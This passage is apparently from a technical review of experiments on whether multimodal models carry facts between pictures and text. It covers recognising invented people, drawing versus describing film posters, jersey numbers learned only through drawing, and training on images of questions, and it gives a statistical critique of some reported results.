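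The researchers then trained copies of the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model. One copy saw only pictures of people and another saw only descriptions, and both had to answer with the person's name. Afterwards, they tested whether each copy could name the same people from a new picture and from a new description. The name was always text, so the fact each copy had to learn was the link between an appearance and a name.

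The models transferred some knowledge in both directions, but more from pictures to text than from text to pictures. The clearest figures come from runs that also taught the favourite numbers. Copies that learned the names from pictures named everyone correctly from new pictures and 62% to 68% of people from descriptions. Copies that learned the names from descriptions named everyone correctly from new descriptions but only 35% or 36% of people from pictures. Random guessing among the 100 names would be right 1% of the time.

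One possible reason for the difference is that a picture shows nearly everything a description might mention, while a description leaves out much of what a picture shows. The difference may not be general, because *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) found the opposite with real cultural facts. Training four vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures raised their scores on text-only versions by only 1.2 to 8.6 points, while training on the text versions raised scores on the picture questions by more. But the models may have already learned many of these facts before the experiment, a problem that using invented people avoids.

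#### What improves the transfer

Wen and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy in the form it hadn't trained on against its accuracy in the form it had. If all the knowledge transferred, the two accuracies would be equal. The slope of the line, which they call the rate of transfer, shows how much of each gain in the trained form carries over to the other.

Training repeatedly on a single picture of each person led to overfitting after about 25 passes. Using a new picture on every pass prevented this and raised accuracy on both pictures and descriptions. Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters also did better on both. Neither varied pictures nor larger models changed the slope much. But with varied pictures, accuracy on descriptions kept rising after accuracy on pictures was almost perfect, so longer training on varied pictures seems to help in a way the slope doesn't reflect.

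The rate of transfer rose when the researchers added a second task in which the model captioned pictures of the same synthetic kind. Captioned photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, had little effect. The model had to give descriptions, not names, in the added task, so the task probably helped by teaching it which words go with this kind of picture. Prompting the model to recall what it had learned in the other form made no significant difference.

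#### Asking for a second fact

The favourite numbers are a harder test, because the model must connect two things it learned separately. In each run, the model learned names from pictures or descriptions, and numbers from pictures, descriptions or names. The last three columns show the percentage of the time it then gave the right number.

| Names learned from | Numbers learned from | Asked with a description | Asked with a picture | Asked with the name |
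|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Descriptions | 100 | 31 | 8 |
| Descriptions | Pictures | 39 | 100 | 5 |
| Descriptions | Names | 11 | 5 | 99 |
| Pictures | Descriptions | 100 | 47 | 7 |
| Pictures | Pictures | 50 | 100 | 7 |
| Pictures | Names | 27 | 65 | 99 |

When the model learned both a name and a number from pictures, it could give either one for a new picture without a mistake. But when given the name and asked for the number, it was right only 7% of the time. Pictures didn't cause this, because the result was almost the same (8%) when the model learned both facts from descriptions. In both cases, the name had appeared only in answers during training. Language models that learn a relation in one direction often can't use it in reverse.

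Pictures helped when the facts formed a chain. A model that learned to go from a picture to a name, and from a name to a number, could go from the picture to the number 65% of the time. With descriptions instead of pictures, the figure was 11%. This is surprising because many vision-language models recognise what a picture shows only late in the network.

#### Details that the answer doesn't need

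Another of their experiments comes closest to testing a fact supplied only in pictures. The researchers printed each person's favourite number on the training pictures but asked only for the name, so no training answer contained the number. When they later tried to get the model to state the numbers, it almost never could.

The model did learn something about the numbers. Its error in naming a person was usually lower when the picture carried that person's real number than when it carried someone else's. After 100 passes, a test based on this difference scored about 70% at telling real numbers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance. The model had probably learned to use the number as one more clue to the name, which is much less than being able to recall the number.

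Models may learn more from writing in pictures at a larger scale. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv3, a family of vision encoders trained on images without captions or labels. The researchers printed 1,561 words, names and nonsense words on photographs and compared the resulting vectors. In the two largest models, 60% of countries had their capital among the ten nearest words, while the older DINOv2 models scored close to zero. These encoders don't write text, so the result shows that images can teach a relation between real words but not that a model could then state it.

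#### Removing a fact in one form

If a model stored a fact learned from pictures in a form fully shared between pictures and text, removing it through text should remove it for pictures too. Wen and colleagues tested this by retraining their models with a different name for each person and measuring how far recall of the original names fell. When the retraining used the same form the model had first learned from, accuracy on pictures and descriptions fell by similar proportions. When a model had learned the names from pictures and was retrained on descriptions, it lost many of the old names for descriptions but kept most of them for pictures. Similarly, when models had learned from descriptions and were retrained on pictures, accuracy fell less on descriptions than on pictures.

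*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to language in three different ways. When knowledge was removed through either text or images, the effect carried over to the other, but unevenly and incompletely, and attacks could easily recover the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### Learning by generating pictures

A model that learns to draw something may still be unable to describe it. *Modal Aphasia*, named after this failure, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. It checked the pictures and descriptions against a list of details for each poster. The descriptions failed 45% of the checks, and the pictures failed about 6%.

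The checks were somewhat unfair to the descriptions. Some tested for invented details that had appeared in the model's own answers, such as a character who isn't on the poster, and nearly all of those details came from the descriptions. When these checks are removed from one round of grading, the descriptions fail 35% of the remaining checks and the pictures fail 5%, which is still a sevenfold gap. Asking the model to visualise the poster before describing it didn't help, though it could not actually draw while reasoning.

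ChatGPT-5 is proprietary, which makes it hard to study further, so the researchers also ran controlled experiments with invented people. They used two open unified models, Janus-Pro with 7 billion parameters and Harmon with 1.5 billion. They made 600 portraits, one for each combination of four eye colours, six hair colours, five hairstyles and five accessories, and gave each a random name. They then trained the models to draw the right portrait from the name. They updated only the language model inside each system, so anything the systems learned about these faces had to be stored there.

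Both models learned to draw faces with mostly correct features. On multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were about a third as accurate, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Multiple-choice questions should have been easier than describing the faces in open-ended text.

To check that the models had not simply memorised 600 whole pictures, the researchers invented words for particular shapes, colours, patterns and positions, and trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. Both models could draw combinations they had never seen, so they had learned what the individual words stood for. Yet Janus-Pro, which put shapes in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, did worse than guessing when asked which position a word meant. It did a little better than guessing on shapes, scoring 23% against 14%.

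### Following a jersey number from picture to answer

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, ran a larger test, which they call Knowledge Transfer Probing. It covers seven kinds of fact, with 50 invented entities for each. One of these is Arvenbrock, a player whose jersey number is 10. The experiment works like this:

1. An image generator makes a picture of the jersey with the number 10, then about 25 edited versions in different settings. Another model discards any pictures that show the wrong number.
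2. The unified model trains on prompts such as "Generate an image of Arvenbrock's jersey", each paired with one of the pictures. The prompts describe the scene but never give the number.
3. The model also trains on 10,000 unrelated text questions, so that it knows how to format an answer.
4. The researchers ask in text, with no picture, what number is on Arvenbrock's jersey. Only 10 counts as correct.
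5. Separately, they have the model draw the jersey again, and a vision-language model checks the name and number in the drawing.

The experiments used three unified models with different designs. BAGEL has separate branches for understanding and generating images, SenseNova-U1 works directly on pixels, and GLM-Omni, an in-house model, converts images into tokens. Each table cell gives the percentage of facts the model drew correctly, then the percentage it stated correctly.

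| Fact | Guessing | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a font | 17 | 20 / 14 | 70 / 16 | 32 / 20 |
| Number of items in a collection | 25 | 42 / 14 | 46 / 24 | 34 / 32 |
| Jersey number | 0 | 4 / 0 | 72 / 2 | 88 / 0 |
| Shape of a badge | 20 | 58 / 10 | 88 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Larger country on a map | 50 | 60 / 24 | 24 / 40 | 98 / 68 |
| Stripes on a flag | 0 | 0 / 0 | 62 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
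| Title of a book | 0 | 36 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 78 / 0 |
| Average | 16 | 31 / 9 | 54 / 15 | 61 / 20 |

The gap is clearest for jersey numbers. SenseNova-U1 drew 44 of the 50 numbers correctly and stated none of them. The drawing test was easier in one respect, because it reused training prompts while the questions were new. But the model could hardly have drawn 44 two-digit numbers by luck, so it must have stored them.

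#### How much of the text recall beats guessing?

Li and colleagues conclude that some facts transfer directly from drawing to text, but the evidence for this is thin. The table has 21 results for stated facts, each based on 50 questions. Nine of these results concern jersey numbers, stripes or titles, which are almost impossible to guess, and only one of the 450 answers to those questions was correct.

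In the other 12 results, only SenseNova-U1 ever beat the guessing rate. It got 16 out of 50 right on counts, where guessing would average 12.5, and a guesser would do at least that well 16% of the time. Its 10 out of 50 on colours would happen by luck 32% of the time. The country question is the only one where it stands out, with 34 out of 50:

$$P(X \ge 34) = \sum_{k=34}^{50} \binom{50}{k}\, 0.5^{50} \approx 0.008$$

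However, there were 12 opportunities for a result like this, and the chance that at least one would be so extreme is about 9%. The result is weak evidence that one model could state one kind of fact.

The guessing rates may be too high. BAGEL got only 12 of the 50 country questions right, far fewer than the 25 expected from coin tosses, so it probably often named neither country. If models sometimes do worse than guessing, SenseNova-U1's 68% is a little more impressive. Testing each model on these questions before it saw the pictures would have given a better baseline than a calculated rate.

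#### Connecting drawing to answering

The models might have stored the facts without any link between the drawing and the question. Li and colleagues tested this by splitting the 50 entities of each kind in half. For one half, they added ten text questions with answers per entity. For the other half, 175 entities in total, the facts still appeared only in pictures, and the researchers tested the models on these. If Arvenbrock was in the test half, the model was trained to state the jersey numbers of 25 other players, but its training data never gave Arvenbrock's number in words.

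Another version added examples that combined the two skills, in which the model drew a picture in the middle of its reasoning, described what the picture showed, and then answered. The table gives average percentage scores on text-only questions. The last column gives scores for the models from the previous column when they could also draw a picture before answering.

| Model | Pictures only | Text questions added | Drawing-and-answering examples also added | Same model, drawing before it answers |
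|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 8.9 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| GLM-Omni | 14.6 | 12.6 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| SenseNova-U1 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

Guessing on the 175 test questions would give about 16%, and luck would typically move that by 2 or 3 points. BAGEL's gains from the added examples therefore only bring it up to the guessing rate. The gains for GLM-Omni and SenseNova-U1 are real. (The first column covers all 50 entities of each kind, so the comparison with it is slightly uneven.)

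Most of the improvement comes from a few kinds of fact. After the text questions alone, SenseNova-U1 named the larger country for all 25 test maps and the right shape for 17 of 25 badges. GLM-Omni needed the joined examples. It then got 16 of 25 shapes right, where guessing would give 5, and described the stripes on 10 of 25 flags. No text had supplied any of these answers. This is probably the best evidence so far that a model can learn a fact by drawing it and later state it in words.

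Even with both kinds of added examples, all three models scored zero on jersey numbers and book titles when they answered directly in text. The question format wasn't the obstacle, since the models could state 72% of the numbers and 76% to 96% of the titles for entities whose answers they had practised. They may have failed because the practice examples covered too few of the possible answers. The 25 practice badges cover all five shapes, while the 25 practice jerseys cover at most a quarter of the numbers from 0 to 99. But coverage can't fully explain the results, since colours and counts also have few possible values and improved little or not at all.

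Li and colleagues report that the joined examples beat text questions for every model, but the difference is only one answer out of 175 for SenseNova-U1 and three for BAGEL. Only GLM-Omni's difference of 25 answers is convincing. To find out what had helped GLM-Omni, they kept the joined examples but trained the model only on the text part. Its score fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, close to the result with text questions alone. The benefit therefore depended on training the model to produce the picture in the same example as the answer.

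#### Drawing before answering

Models did better when they drew the entity and then read the answer off their own drawing (last column of the table). On jersey numbers, scores rose from zero to 4% for BAGEL, 36% for GLM-Omni and 20% for SenseNova-U1. In one example, SenseNova-U1 gave 69 as the number of a player called Dulmark. When it drew the jersey first, it drew the correct number, 31, and gave that as its answer.

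This works much like writing down the name of a pictured landmark before answering a question about it. In both cases the model turns what it has stored into a form it can use as input. The same method helps in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Niu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) taught unified models the profiles of invented characters in words and then asked for pictures that depended on those profiles. Most model designs failed, but they did substantially better when they could reason in words first.

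Li and colleagues also report that models were more likely to state a fact correctly if they could draw it. After the joined examples, SenseNova-U1 correctly stated 44% of the facts it drew correctly, compared with 8% of those it drew wrongly. But these figures pool all seven kinds of fact. A model that is good at both drawing and stating shapes, and bad at both for flags, would show the same pattern even if, within each kind, it was no more likely to state the facts it could draw. Comparing facts of the same kind would rule out this explanation or confirm it.

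### Concepts missing from one kind of training

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the same question with concepts rather than facts about entities. It used CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple objects whose contents are known exactly. Each scene provided a picture to generate, a caption and questions about the picture. To test whether drawing teaches a concept such as "yellow", the researchers removed every caption and question that mentioned yellow but left yellow objects in the drawing examples. They also ran the reverse test, removing the concept only from the drawing examples. A control run removed it from the captions, questions and drawing examples.

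Colours and shapes didn't transfer between reading and drawing in either direction. A model that had learned to draw yellow objects did no better on questions about yellow than one that had never seen the concept. Spatial relations, sizes and counts did transfer from reading to drawing, but only counting showed any benefit from drawing to reading, and it was slight.

These questions came with a picture, so they test whether the model can apply a word to what it sees, not whether it can recall a fact from memory. They are still relevant because the researchers found that drawing had taught the models something they couldn't yet use. When the models were trained for 2,000 more steps on data that included the missing colour or shape, those that had already drawn it learned to answer questions about it faster, and their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 points higher than that of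 models new to the concept. Reading gave almost no head start for learning to draw colours and only a small one for shapes.

This agrees with the effect of the added text questions on SenseNova-U1. In both studies, learning to draw something left knowledge in the weights, and a small amount of further training let the model use it in answers. The CLEVR models needed examples of the missing concept itself, while SenseNova-U1 needed only examples about other entities.

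### Showing the model a picture of the text

Pictures can also help a model learn a fact it is already given in words. In *Multimodal View Training*, Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. One version of the training data gave each question only as text. Another also gave it as synthetic speech and as an image of the printed question, with the same text answer each time. Every version contained the same facts.

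The researchers then asked 600 of the questions in new wording. They scored recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appear, in order, in the model's answer. Training on text alone gave 42.3%. Adding speech and images raised this to 50.7%, and giving more weight to whichever form was hardest for the model raised it to 57.5%, 15.2 points above text alone. Because recall counts matching words, the gain doesn't measure how many more facts the model learned.

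To explain the gain, Kulshreshtha and colleagues split each weight update into a part tied to the fact and a part tied to the form of the question, such as its exact wording. A reworded question benefits fully from the part tied to the fact but only partly from the rest. Under their simplifying assumptions, the share of the training gain that carries over to a reworded question is

$$\nu = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1+\Pi}$$

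Here ρ is the share of the original wording's cues that survive rewording, and Π is a quantity that adding another form can raise but never lower. Suppose that ρ = 0, that each form's cues are as strong as the fact itself, and that the cues of different forms are unrelated. Then Π equals the number of forms, and ν is 1 − 1/2, or 50%, with text alone and 1 − 1/4, or 75%, with text, speech and images. ν rises because the cues interfere with each other, so more of the learning goes into the fact.

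If this is right, pictures aren't special, and any sufficiently different version of the question should help. The results support this. Adding one machine-written paraphrase of each question, with no speech or images, raised recall to 54.6%, most of the way to 57.5%. Paraphrases and the extra forms together raised it to 73.9%. The method also worked for four text-only language models, which the researchers temporarily connected to speech and image encoders. Their recall rose by 17.8 points on average, and they kept the gain after the researchers removed the encoders.

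The benefit was much larger for questions shown as images. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the model's existing answers with new ones, for example changing the location of a feature called Ulysses Colles from Mars to the Moon. After training on text alone, the model scored 95.2% on the new answers when they asked the original questions in text, but 4.9% when the same questions appeared as printed images. After training on all three forms, it scored above 99% on both. The images contained exactly the same words as the text, so training on text alone had tied the new answers to the text form of the questions.
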